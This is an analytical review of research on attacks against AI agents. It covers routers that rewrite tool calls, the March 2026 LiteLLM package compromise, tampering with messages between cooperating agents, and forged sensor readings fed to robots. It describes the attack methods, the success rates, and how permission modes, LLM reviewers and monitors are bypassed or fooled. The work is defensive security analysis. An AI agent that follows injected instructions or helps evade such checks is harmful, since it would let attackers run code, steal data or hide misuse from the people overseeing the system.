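To test whether agent software would notice a rewritten tool call, Liu and colleagues built a malicious router called Mine. They sent 1,000 requests per type of attack through each of four agents: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenClaw and OpenCode. None checked whether the response had been altered. The altered calls arrived in a valid format in 100% of cases when Mine rewrote a command and in 99.6% when it swapped a package name. Crosley stresses that these rates measure only arrival. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the action.

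Fu and colleagues measured what happens after an altered response reaches the agent. Their framework, SIDEL, first records a normal run of a programming task through a router. It then replays the provider's recorded responses to the agent, altering one at a randomly chosen turn. Since everything else comes from the recording, a difference between the two runs more likely comes from the alteration than from the model answering differently the second time.

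They altered responses in four ways, in increasing order of subtlety:

- **Substitution:** the router discards the provider's response and sends only a malicious tool call.
- **Appending:** the router keeps the whole response and adds a malicious call after the legitimate ones.
- **Polishing:** the router inserts a malicious call, and a language model rewrites the explanation to fit it.
- **Distribution alignment:** the router generates a new response by blending the model's word probabilities with and without the malicious call in view, which leaves no visible seam.

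The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four purposes: running malicious code, introducing bugs, leaking private data and tampering with software packages. Of these, 277 were shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing ones. The researchers tried each call on three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real software bugs, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration. The main measure is the defence success rate, the share of those runs in which the agent's side denied the malicious call before execution.

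Without added protection, the rate was 0% for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode under all four kinds of alteration. This follows almost directly from the settings, because each agent ran in a mode that executes well-formed tool calls without asking. The experiment confirms that none of the four has a hidden step that would refuse such a call. Subtlety made no difference because no one was reading the explanations meant to make an altered call convincing.

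### Permission modes and automatic approval

The rate stayed at 0% when Fu and colleagues tested more cautious settings: Claude Code's *plan*, *acceptEdits* and *auto* modes, Codex's *Auto*, Cursor's *Auto-review* and OpenCode's *Plan*. This result is more informative because several of these modes are supposed to restrict or review the agent's actions.

Fu and colleagues explain two of the failures. In Claude Code's plan mode, an instruction in the model's prompt limits the agent to reading files. The model follows the instruction, but the instruction does not stop a router from adding a call afterwards. In modes with automatic review, the agent sends its review requests through the same router, which could also alter the verdict. The results do not show whether the router changed a review, the review found nothing wrong, or no review took place. In the one run the paper describes in detail,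 the router made the agent download and run a remote script during work on a code-formatting tool, and no review occurred.

They offer no explanation for *acceptEdits*. That mode accepts file edits automatically, but most of the 400 samples were shell commands, and it is unclear what approved them. They left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks the user for approval, because they wanted to test automated behaviour without human decisions.

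Every 0% figure therefore comes from a run in which no person approved the tool call. Liu and colleagues' counts of injecting routers do not depend on approval, since they are based on rewritten calls, and a router can steal credentials without executing anything on the client. An approval prompt would let the user object, but it would show the altered command without the original for comparison. Someone fixing a code formatter might well object to a script from an unknown website, but a package name that is wrong by two letters is easier to miss. None of these studies measured how often people miss such a change.

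Changing the model made no difference either. Fu and colleagues tested the substitution attack on Claude Code in the mode without prompts, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, and the defence rate was 0% for all four. The attack also did little visible damage to the agent's work. The share of tasks it completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with either DeepSeek model and by about 7.3 points with the other two, and runs took between 0.30 and 2.13 extra turns. The test used only three tasks, so the differences between the models mean little.

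### Filters, reviewers and logs on the client's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can add without help from the router or the provider. All the results come from samples that their own scripts generated.

The policy gate blocks shell commands that download from domains or install packages that are not on its approved lists. It is *fail-closed*: it blocks whatever its rules do not permit. It stopped all 500 rewritten commands and all 500 swapped packages, and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands, all of them downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. Crosley noticed that the paper describes the gate once with a package list and once without. A gate that checked only domains would let swapped packages through, because they come from the same trusted registry as the real ones. The gate stopped no attacks from attackers who knew its rules and used only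 approved sources.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random arguments. It flagged 89.0% of rewritten commands, 50.0% of swapped packages and 50.9% of attacks that waited for a trigger, along with 6.7% of harmless calls. That false alarm rate is a serious drawback if attacks are rare. If a router altered one call in 1,000, the screen would flag about 67 harmless calls for each altered call it checked, and only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost no swapped packages.

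The append-only log lets a user find out later which sessions and credentials a bad router handled, but it does not prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes and records the request, the response, the router's address and a hash of the raw response. Because the log contains responses only as they reached the client, an investigator would also need the provider's record of what the model produced to prove that a router changed a call.

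Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of approved domains and packages, and it stopped only 31% to 44% of their malicious calls. The policy gate stopped 100%, but the difference is largely due to the attacks tested. Liu and colleagues' benchmark for the gate contained only downloads and installations, which the gate checks, while many of Fu and colleagues' attacks involve neither. For example, the list can't catch a file with a deliberate bug if the file names no domain or package.

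They also tried language models as reviewers. Before a tool call ran, a reviewer received a summary of the task and the recent calls and decided whether to allow the call. In the table below, the number before the slash is the percentage of malicious calls the reviewer denied, and the number after it is the percentage of denied calls that were harmless.

| Check | Substitution | Appending | Polishing | Distribution alignment |
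| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved list | 34.9 / 35.5 | 44.1 / 29.7 | 31.1 / 43.9 | 30.8 / 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 / 21.1 | 48.3 / 24.9 | 41.8 / 24.0 | 39.8 / 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1 / 9.0 | 42.4 / 13.9 | 41.5 / 12.9 | 39.1 / 14.3 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9 / 41.0 | 40.3 / 49.2 | 42.8 / 53.2 | 44.4 / 51.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0 / 14.9 | 51.1 / 15.8 | 51.8 / 20.4 | 50.8 / 19.6 |

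The number after the slash is the share of denied calls that were harmless. It cannot be compared with the 6.7% for anomaly screening, which is the share of harmless calls that were flagged. When Kimi reviewed polished attacks, for instance, more than half of the calls it denied were harmless, but this does not show what share of all harmless calls it denied.

Reviewers did better against substitution than against the subtler attacks, which suggests that a plausible explanation misleads them. I would not draw conclusions from the smaller differences.

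The approved list does not take explanations into account, yet its rate varied by 13 points between kinds of attack, and Fu and colleagues do not explain why. The reviewers also never examined edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples, so they could have stopped at most about 88% of the attacks.

The best reviewer still let about half of the subtler attacks through, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being denied, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. However, the user might abandon the router after the first denial.

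These reviewers connected to their models through the providers' official addresses, so their traffic did not pass through the router. A developer who uses a router to save money could do the same, but this does not help someone who uses one because the provider does not serve their country.

### Altered code that passes its tests

Developers often rely on a project's tests to check an agent's work. Luo and colleagues examined whether such tests would expose a router that changes the code itself. Their malicious router weakened the security of a correct bug fix while preserving what the code did, and had the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match.

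For real bugs in Django, a web framework, the altered fix passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases. On APPS, a larger collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. Luo and colleagues call this "False-Green Verification", after the green mark that signals a passing test. The public tests checked functionality, and a project with good security tests would presumably catch more. Detectors that inspect content for malicious patterns found only 30% of the attacks on coding tasks.

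The researchers ran these attacks themselves, so the percentages show what a capable router could do, not how routers on the market behave. They conclude that the provider should sign the parts of a response that the client executes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead proposes running the router in an attested enclave, which is protected hardware that can prove which code it runs.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

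An honest operator can also lose control of a router's software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. People and automated systems typically install LiteLLM from PyPI 15 to 20 million times a week.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised days earlier. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also names Trivy as the suspected origin and says the attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package rather than the intended one. According to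 Crosley, Liu and colleagues' paper gives the same account. PyPI's account is more credible because PyPI investigated the incident with LiteLLM's maintainers.

Estimates of how many downloads occurred, and over how long, differ. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so they differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Neither count measures the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times.

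The malware stole credentials. Datadog Security Labs' technical analysis, *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), does not describe any rewriting of tool calls. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues present the incident as large-scale tool-call injection, which goes beyond this evidence. However, both compromised versions of LiteLLM had malicious code in the file that runs its router, and the malware regularly contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever program it found there. On a machine that served as a router, such a program could have altered every response that passed through.

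Many organisations that used LiteLLM as a shared router probably avoided the malicious releases. Its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the router, fixes the exact version of each component, so it never fetched those releases. LiteLLM's own cloud service was also unaffected. Software that automatically installed the newest version was at greater risk. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

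Operators who run their own router avoid anonymous resellers but are still exposed to flaws in the router software. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-84377) that let any authenticated user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM released fixes in August 2026. Anyone who had exploited the flaw before then could still have working keys, so Crosley advises operators who shared an affected router with people they do not fully trust to replace the keys as well as update the software.

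## Altered messages between cooperating language-model agents

Altering a message between two language-model agents has a less certain effect than rewriting a tool call at a router. The client simply runs the rewritten call, whereas the receiving model may reject the altered message, ignore it or pass it on.

In a multi-agent system, developers divide a job among several language-model agents with different roles. In a software team, one agent may write the requirements, another the design and another the code. The programming agent may never receive the user's request, so its observation is the designing agent's report. In the notation used for the payment agent, *o* is the report the designing agent wrote and *o′* is the report the programming agent received.

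Suppose the company replaces its payment agent with such a team. One agent summarises the invoice, a second compares the summary with the contract, and a third orders the payment. An attacker who can alter messages between the first two agents can still change account A to account B. The attacker can also add a sentence claiming that the supplier has changed banks, or tell the second agent that someone has already checked the contract.

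Free-text messages between agents, such as summaries, are hard to validate. A program can reject a tool call that contains an unknown field or names a package missing from an approved list, but an honest agent could word a summary in countless ways, so the recipient has no expected text to compare it with. Summaries also mix findings with requests, and the recipient is supposed to act on requests from the agents it works with. In *ACIARENA*, a set of security tests for multi-agent systems, An, Li and colleagues (2026) found that messages from malicious agents often lack the patterns that earlier detectors look for and can be indistinguishable from honest ones.

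### Agent-in-the-Middle

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (February 2025), He, Lin and colleagues tested an attacker who can reach only the messages sent to one agent, the victim. The attacker knows the team's task but not how the agents are arranged or which models they use, and cannot touch the other agents, their tools or the other channels. The attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, uses a separate language model that reads the intercepted messages, judges how well its earlier instructions worked, and writes new ones for the victim. The victim's replies then spread the effect through the other channels.

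The attacker had one of two goals. In the targeted attack, the attacker tried to make the team produce a specific wrong output. For multiple-choice questions, this was the letter four places after the correct one (F instead of B), and for programming tasks, it was an extra function that lists the user's files. In the denial-of-service attack, the attacker tried to make the team refuse the task.

He and colleagues built their teams in AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o as the default model for the agents and the attacker. They arranged the agents in four ways:

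- **Chain:** three agents pass messages in one direction, and the last one answers.
- **Tree:** two parent agents have two child agents each. The children discuss the question and report to their parent, and the parents settle the answer.
- **Complete:** three agents can all read one another's messages, and a separate model acts as judge.
- **Random:** the system draws new connections among four agents for each task, and a judge again decides.

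The victim was the second agent in every structure except the tree, where it was one of the four children. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the AutoGen teams. MBPP is a set of 974 short programming tasks.

| Structure | Wrong letter, biology | Wrong letter, physics | Extra function, MBPP | Refusal, biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 93.1 | 87.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
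| Tree | 40.7 | 45.4 | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| Complete | 43.9 | 50.9 | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| Random | 51.5 | 40.8 | 76.8 | 89.2 |

The Camel results are harder to use because the figures for the tree and complete structures are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

Each benchmark question has four options, A to D, so F was never a possible answer. A program that accepted only those four letters would have stopped every successful wrong-letter attack. An incorrect letter from A to D would have passed that check and might also have been harder for the other agents to notice, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a more careful attacker would do.

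### How structure and position change the result

In a chain, the third agent receives messages only from the second, so if the attacker misleads the second agent, the first agent's correct analysis does not reach the third. In the complete structure, the third agent and the judge also read the first agent's message, which arrives through a channel the attacker does not control. He et al. add that discussion lets honest agents challenge a visible error.

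An extra function is a less visible error. It does not interfere with the rest of the program, so the other agents have little reason to object, and the success rate on MBPP stayed above 75% in every structure. Making the agents refuse a task is also easy, since they need only stop working.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure. The tree has six agents and the chain three, so one misled agent makes up a smaller share of the tree. The victim in the tree was also at the bottom, far from the final answer. When He and colleagues moved the attack from a child to a parent, the wrong-letter rate on biology questions rose from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete structure, moving it from the second speaker to the third raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, slightly above the rate for the chain. The complete structure therefore offered almost no protection when the attacker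 could reach the last speaker. For a defender with limited resources, protecting the last messages before the answer would be more effective than relying on a particular structure.

More persuasive attacker prompts also worked better. He and colleagues wrote the prompts at three levels of persuasiveness and used the highest by default. In the AutoGen tree, the wrong-letter rate was 19.5% at the lowest level, 27.1% at the middle one and 40.7% at the highest. They also report a higher rate with a stronger attacking model, 57.9% for GPT-4o compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.5 in the same setting. However, their main results give 43.9% as the GPT-4o figure, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

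### Why MetaGPT failed and ChatDev partly resisted

MetaGPT and ChatDev are existing multi-agent systems modelled on software companies. He et al. tried to make these systems include the file-listing function in the programs they wrote, attacking one role at a time.

In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded at least 75.7% of the time through every role, from product manager to engineer. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or chief product officer agents, but it succeeded 45.4% to 55.9% of the time through the chief technology officer and 60.1% to 69.3% through the programmer.

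He and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's weakness to its chain structure, which has no step for monitoring or correction. ChatDev specifies a goal and an output for each phase, which restricts what agents can usefully say to each other. A request for an extra function does not fit a phase that produces no code, but the technology officer and the programmer take part in the coding phase, where new functions are expected.

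ChatDev's zero results apply only to this goal. An attacker who wanted to change the product's requirements might have had more success through the chief executive agent, since requirements are a normal subject at that stage. The last position is also not always the riskiest. In MetaGPT, the engineer agent writes the code but was the hardest target on both standard programming benchmarks, and the paper does not explain why.

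MetaGPT's 100% success rates all come from SoftwareDev, a set of software projects that was only partly public. ChatDev's rates on the same set, 45.4% and 63.6%, match 5 and 7 successes out of 11, which suggests that only 11 projects were tested. If so, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

### Small changes over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle's instructions are conspicuous, but He and colleagues did not measure how often someone checking the messages would notice them. Yan, Zhou and colleagues included detection in their tests in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (August 2025). Their attack, MAST, spreads its changes over several rounds, can leave a round untouched, and keeps each altered message close to the original in meaning and wording. It assumes a stronger attacker than Agent-in-the-Middle does, one who controls some of the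 team's channels and watches them for a long time.

A language model called the tamper defender checked whether each message fitted its sender, whether it was relevant to the task, and whether it contained anything suspicious. The agents and the defender all ran on Llama-3.1-70B. Yan and colleagues tested six sets of tasks with the agents arranged in a chain, a hierarchy and a flat structure where all agents discuss as equals. They also ran Agent-in-the-Middle under the same conditions. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the 18 combinations of task set and structure. A higher stealth score means that the defender flagged messages less often.

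| Attack | Success rate (%) | Stealth score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAST | 71.8–95.3 | 67.5–82.6 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, targeted | 47.6–81.8 | 29.6–48.5 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 62.2–84.6 | 12.1–31.9 |

These runs, which used a different model, support He and colleagues' finding about structure. The targeted attack on biology questions succeeded 71.5% of the time in the chain and 47.6% in the hierarchy. For MAST, the gap narrowed to 81.3% against 77.6%. On collaborative coding tasks, the hierarchy was the most vulnerable structure, with a success rate of 95.3%, compared with 85.4% for the flat structure. A hierarchy seems to help much more against an attacker who insists on one obvious error than against one who adapts.

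Part of MAST's advantage comes from how Yan and colleagues define success. MAST chooses its own goal for each task and succeeds if that goal appears in the final output, whereas Agent-in-the-Middle has to achieve a goal fixed in advance. An attacker who can choose a goal that suits the task has an easier job than an equally skilled attacker who can't.

Keeping altered messages close to their original meaning reduced the attacker's success rate only slightly. When Yan and colleagues removed that constraint, success on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 74.6% to 79.1%, while the stealth score fell from 71.0% to 49.2%. On the collaborative tasks, removing it did not raise the success rate. A checker will therefore not stop most attackers just by forcing them to be subtle.

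Even so, the checker may be more useful than the stealth scores suggest, because MAST usually needs several altered messages. If the score counts messages, and the defender independently flags one altered message in four, it will flag at least one of three about 58% of the time:

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

Whether anyone could use such a checker also depends on how often it flags honest messages, which the main results do not report.

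The small model that directs MAST's planning also needs specialised training to work well. It succeeded 32% to 36% of the time before training and 75% to 90% afterwards. GPT-4o succeeded 51% to 64% of the time without that training.

### Message poisoning compared with other attacks

ACIArena (An et al., April 2026) compares attacks that alter messages with attacks that enter a team of agents in other ways. It has 1,356 test cases and 28 attacks on six multi-agent systems. An attacker can plant instructions in what an agent reads, change the description of an agent's role, or replace a message in transit (message poisoning). The attacker aims to make the team do something other than its task (hijacking), stop it from doing its task well (disruption), or extract confidential data (exfiltration).

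Message poisoning had the most variable results. It was almost always successful at disruption but ineffective at exfiltration, probably because a single false message can disrupt a task, while exfiltration also requires that some agent has the data and that the data reaches the final answer. Planted input had the highest success rate in most cases of hijacking and exfiltration. Altered role descriptions were slightly less effective but more consistent.

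An and colleagues conclude that structure alone does not explain how well a team resists hijacking. CAMEL and AgentVerse have the same number of agents, yet hijacking succeeded in 20.3% of coding cases in CAMEL and 48.1% in AgentVerse, counting all three points of entry. CAMEL's lower rate is weaker evidence of resistance than it would be if the two teams were equally capable. Without an attack, CAMEL solved only 14.4% of the coding tasks, compared with AgentVerse's 57.8%, and a team that rarely finishes the user's task is also less likely to finish the attacker's. The kind of task had a larger effect. In LLM Debate, where agents criticise one another's solutions, hijacking succeeded in 100% of coding cases and 16.9% of mathematical ones.

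ACIArena also includes a defence called ACI-Sentinel. After each agent finishes, another model removes everything from its message that does not help to answer the user's question. On coding tasks in AutoGen, this reduced successful hijacking from 92.8% to 8.1% and exfiltration from 54.0% to 0.2%, but disruption only from 96.4% to 82.9%. In AgentVerse, disruption rose from 60.4% to 73.8%. The filter is good at removing unrelated instructions, but a false answer to the user's question is relevant and can get through. Attacks optimised against the filter raised hijacking in AutoGen from 6.7% to 36.7%.

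### Tests with newer models

The agents in all of these tests ran on models from 2024 or earlier. An and colleagues found that stronger models did not make teams more secure, but the strongest model they tested was GPT-4o, and they cite cost as the reason they did not test newer ones.

More recently, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B in teams of four agents in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. Each agent does part of a task and forwards the rest with the results so far. The necessary facts are split among the agents so that none can solve the task alone.

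Laws and colleagues made one randomly chosen agent malicious and assumed that messages between honest agents arrive unmodified, so they did not test an on-path attacker. Still, an attacker who edited an honest agent's outgoing message could give the next agent the same false text, so the results are a reasonable guide to how newer models handle altered messages.

| Change to the message | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
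| --- | --- | --- |
| False result for the current step | 46% | 86% |
| Altered record of earlier work | 43% | 56% |
| Rewritten task | 100% | 100% |

These are shares of the tasks that the team solved without an attacker, counting only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached that agent in 71% of the runs with false results, so false results made the team fail about a third of all the tasks it would otherwise have solved (0.71 × 0.46 ≈ 0.33).

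The Qwen figures may be too high. The Qwen team solved only 38 of 100 runs when no one was attacking, and a team that unreliable might fail some of the same tasks on a second try even without an attack. The gpt-6.1-sol team solved 91, so its figures should be less affected by this error.

Newer models offer some protection against false results, because later agents may correct an error before it reaches the final answer. They offered none against a rewritten task, because every later agent can do its work correctly and still answer the wrong question. Signatures would expose a rewritten task or an altered record, but not a false result that a malicious agent produced and signed.

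### When an attacker could hold this position

Many teams of agents have no network channel between them. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly run in a single software environment, where agents exchange messages through function calls or inter-process communication. An attacker who could alter those messages in transit could probably alter the agents as well. Anthropic made a similar argument about malware on a user's own computer.

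Message tampering is a more realistic threat when agents run on different servers, perhaps belonging to different companies. Even then, TLS protects messages from someone who merely shares the network, so the attacker needs an unprotected connection or control of an intermediary, such as a message broker or gateway.

He and colleagues justify their attacker model by citing eavesdropping techniques from a 2009 distributed-systems textbook, which An and colleagues also cite. Eavesdropping lets an attacker read messages, but Agent-in-the-Middle also requires changing them. He and colleagues' experiments assume the attacker already has this access, and ACIArena simulates it by modifying the test software. The success rates in both papers therefore show what can happen once an attacker has access, but don't measure how often attackers could gain it.

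A model API router is a more plausible attacker than an eavesdropper. Each agent must include the other agents' messages in requests to its own model, so a router that serves the whole team can read and change all of them, even if the agents run on one computer. It would be more powerful than He and colleagues' attacker because it could reach every agent, including the last to speak.

### New instructions and false data

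Agent-in-the-Middle and the altered invoice attack both use a compromised channel. The invoice attack only changes a value, while Agent-in-the-Middle sends the victim new instructions and depends on the victim following them. Agent-in-the-Middle is therefore close to prompt injection, except that the instructions arrive by a different route.

A more authoritative tone doubled the attack's success rate in the AutoGen tree, but it should have made little difference if the attacker had only changed a value. He and colleagues therefore measured what a compromised channel allows together with how readily GPT-4o followed suspicious instructions from another agent. Later models may follow such instructions less readily, as Claude did when it refused McHugh's planted commands, yet be no better at detecting a changed account number.

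MAST falls between the two because it edits genuine messages but still uses suggestive wording to steer the recipient. Laws and colleagues' false results are closer to the invoice, but their tasks spread facts among four agents, so the team has some chance of noticing a contradiction. The payment agents would have that chance only if the contract or another record named the supplier's account.

### Protocol pivoting

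In October 2026, several news sites reported attacks in which agents relayed bad instructions over channels that worked correctly. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, calls this "protocol pivoting". In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, Antipov (2026) explains that the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach whatever is available through another.

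An attacker first gets an instruction to an agent with weak safeguards, such as a translation agent. That agent passes the instruction on as an ordinary task, and a second agent carries it out because it trusts other internal agents. The second agent may have access to stored credentials or to servers that outsiders cannot reach. The attacker can sometimes make a server send requests to other machines inside the company's network.

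*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government have acknowledged vulnerabilities connected with MCP. The original account appears to be an Ars Technica article that The New Oil (2026) shared on Mastodon on 7 October. The French headline is nearly a translation of the one in that post, so the news reports are probably not independent confirmations.

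Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack begins. Nobody alters a message in transit, so a signature on each one would be valid. But the new name draws attention to the authority an instruction can gain when a trusted agent repeats it, which "prompt injection" leaves out. An agent may accept a request from a cooperating agent that it would reject from an unknown sender. Agent-in-the-Middle relies on this too, since the attacker alters messages to one agent and the others trust what that agent then sends them.

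The two flaws the reports describe in most detail are more ordinary. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases followed redirects to internal addresses without properly checking them, a flaw that Google rated 8 out of 10 for severity. Rapid7's data export tool let an attacker insert content into a database query, a flaw rated 2.7. Both companies have fixed their software. Google restricted the addresses its server may contact, which helps whether the request comes from an agent or a person, so its case is only weak evidence of a new weakness in how agents trust each other.

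Antipov places the problem where MCP meets the protocols that agents use among themselves, although some headlines blame MCP alone. He advises developers to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and to require separate authorisation for sensitive actions. For the team of payment agents, a message from another agent would then never be enough to approve a new bank account, whether an attacker had altered the message or the sending agent had repeated false information it had received.

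## False sensor readings in robots, vehicles and control systems

Much like the payment agent, a robot divides its work among separate components, in its case a sensor driver, a controller or language model, and a motor controller. These components usually exchange messages over a shared bus, and an attacker who can write to the bus can make the robot turn, stop or keep moving when it shouldn't. Engineers studied false readings in control systems long before anyone connected a language model to a robot, so this setting has the most developed theory of what a recipient can detect from the readings alone.

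### Publishing and subscribing in ROS

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of libraries and tools for building a robot's software out of separate programs, called nodes. A node publishes messages to a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. In a wheeled robot, for example, a lidar sensor measures distances with laser light, and its driver publishes the scans to one topic. A navigation node subscribes to that topic and publishes speeds to a second topic, which the motor controller subscribes to.

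Developers can replace a lidar with another model, or with a recording, without changing the navigation node, because the node accepts any correctly formatted scan regardless of who published it. An attacker can therefore forge a message just by joining the bus, without being positioned between two nodes.

The first version, ROS 1, did not authenticate publishers or subscribers. According to *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019), it was designed for flexibility above everything else, which made it less secure. *SoK* (2025), a security survey of humanoid robots, cites a demonstration in which false publishers and subscribers injected commands and took over endpoints. Developers later wrote security extensions for ROS 1, but *Securing Swarms* (2025) describes them as too immature and poorly maintained to protect it adequately.

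### What DDS Security and SROS2 add

ROS 2 carries its messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard. DDS alone does not solve the problem. By default, any program can join a DDS network without authentication, as Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, point out. An extension called DDS Security adds three protections that ROS 2 can use:

- **Authentication:** each participant has a private key and a certificate from an authority that the others trust. Participants prove their identities to each other before they communicate.
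- **Access control:** a signed file lists the topics to which a participant may publish or subscribe. A hijacked camera node cannot send motor commands if its file doesn't permit that.
- **Cryptography:** participants encrypt messages and attach authentication codes, short tags that only a holder of the right key can compute.

SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 features and tools that creates the keys and files for DDS Security and turns it on. Together they provide integrity and authenticity between the publishing and subscribing programs. Freshness is less certain. *SoK* reports that researchers found a flaw in DDS Security's encryption protocol that lets an attacker replay old messages even when security is on.

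ROS 2's security features are off by default, according to its official documentation. Even after an operator turns them on, a program with missing or faulty security files still starts, without protection, unless the operator has also chosen strict enforcement. Protected programs will not communicate with an unprotected one, so a single faulty program would probably just lose contact with the others. But if every program has the same fault, the robot may work normally and give its operator no reason to suspect that its messages are unprotected.

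In a survey of ROS users cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots, and only 26% had invested anything. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), the work of configuring the system and managing certificates often leads teams to give up on security altogether.

### False readings from a correctly secured arm

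A robot can also send false readings with every protection switched on. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated this on a physical Franka robot arm running SROS2. Their code ran alongside the robot's own programs and altered messages before SROS2 encrypted and authenticated them, so the false readings arrived with valid protection.

The arm's task was to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Shen and colleagues took control of the arm and made it do something else while a monitoring program displayed the intended movement. The attack succeeded in all 200 trials, 100 with SROS2 and 100 without it. It added less than 3 milliseconds of delay, compared with about 33 milliseconds between the arm's reports of its joint positions.

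The researchers also tested four detectors on the false readings, with 100 attacks against each.

| Detector | Attacks that passed |
| --- | --- |
| Are positions, speeds and forces within normal limits? | 98% |
| Does the reported speed match the change in position? | 100% |
| Do the joints vibrate together as they do in a real arm? | 95% |
| Do the readings vary over time as they do on real hardware? | 87% |

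The paper doesn't report how the four detectors would perform together. If they failed independently, about 81% of attacks would pass all four (0.98 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.87 ≈ 0.81). The second detector caught no attacks because the attackers calculated all the false readings from a single simulated movement, so the reported speeds and positions agreed exactly.

This attacker resembles a compromised endpoint more than an on-path attacker. The code needs no administrator rights, but it must get onto the robot, for example inside a ready-made software package. Shen and colleagues found that packages from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 10.2% of 74.7 million downloads. This suggests a plausible way in, though they don't claim that any of those packages are malicious.

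Anthropic's argument about attackers who are already on the computer is weaker for the robot arm, because the person or machine checking the arm's work is somewhere else. An attacker who misused the arm would risk discovery, but false readings can hide the misuse by making it look like a completed task.

Shen and colleagues proposed but did not build secure hardware in the sensor that would sign and number each reading, so that protection would start at the sensor instead of the publishing program. This would protect the readings but not the commands, so an attacker could still misdirect the arm, although genuine readings would then reveal the movement. The experiment was also limited because the attackers forged only the final camera image, not live video, and assumed that the checker had no trusted sensor of its own.

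### Tests on robots that language models control

The Franka experiment concerned the robot's software, not a weakness in a particular model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested how a language model responds to false readings, using a simulated wheeled robot on a ROS 2 bus without security. One program reduced the lidar's 360 distances to eight directions and labelled each "clear" or "close". Another added these labels to the prompt for the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which chose to drive forward, turn left or stop.

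Dorzhiev published three kinds of false scan, 30 times each:

| False scan | What the robot did |
| --- | --- |
| An obstacle ahead, with every other direction clear | Turned left in all 30 runs |
| Obstacles in all eight directions | Stopped in all 30 runs |
| A clear path ahead, with obstacles in the other seven directions | Stopped in all 30 runs |

The 90 successes are less informative than they appear. The model ran at the setting that minimises random variation, so 30 repetitions of one scan are close to a single test. No genuine lidar data was published alongside the false scans, whereas a working sensor would have kept publishing to the same topic. Dorzhiev says that 100% is the expected result because the controller did not compare the scan with any other source.

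An attacker on such a bus could also have sent commands directly to the motors. Dorzhiev argues that false scans are harder to detect than direct commands, because the model itself issues the resulting commands and the log contains an obstacle that justifies them. A safety monitor that approves any command the model has chosen would let these commands through. He notes that authentication on the bus would stop this attacker from publishing. It would not stop code like Shen and colleagues'.

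Dorzhiev also planted written instructions, as in ordinary prompt injection. Three versions succeeded against the same DeepSeek model in 99%, 93% and 61% of 100 runs each, and two of the four other models always resisted the most direct version. The false scans contained no instruction that a model could resist. These results fit those of the ToolJack test, but Dorzhiev tried the scans on only one model, which limits the comparison.

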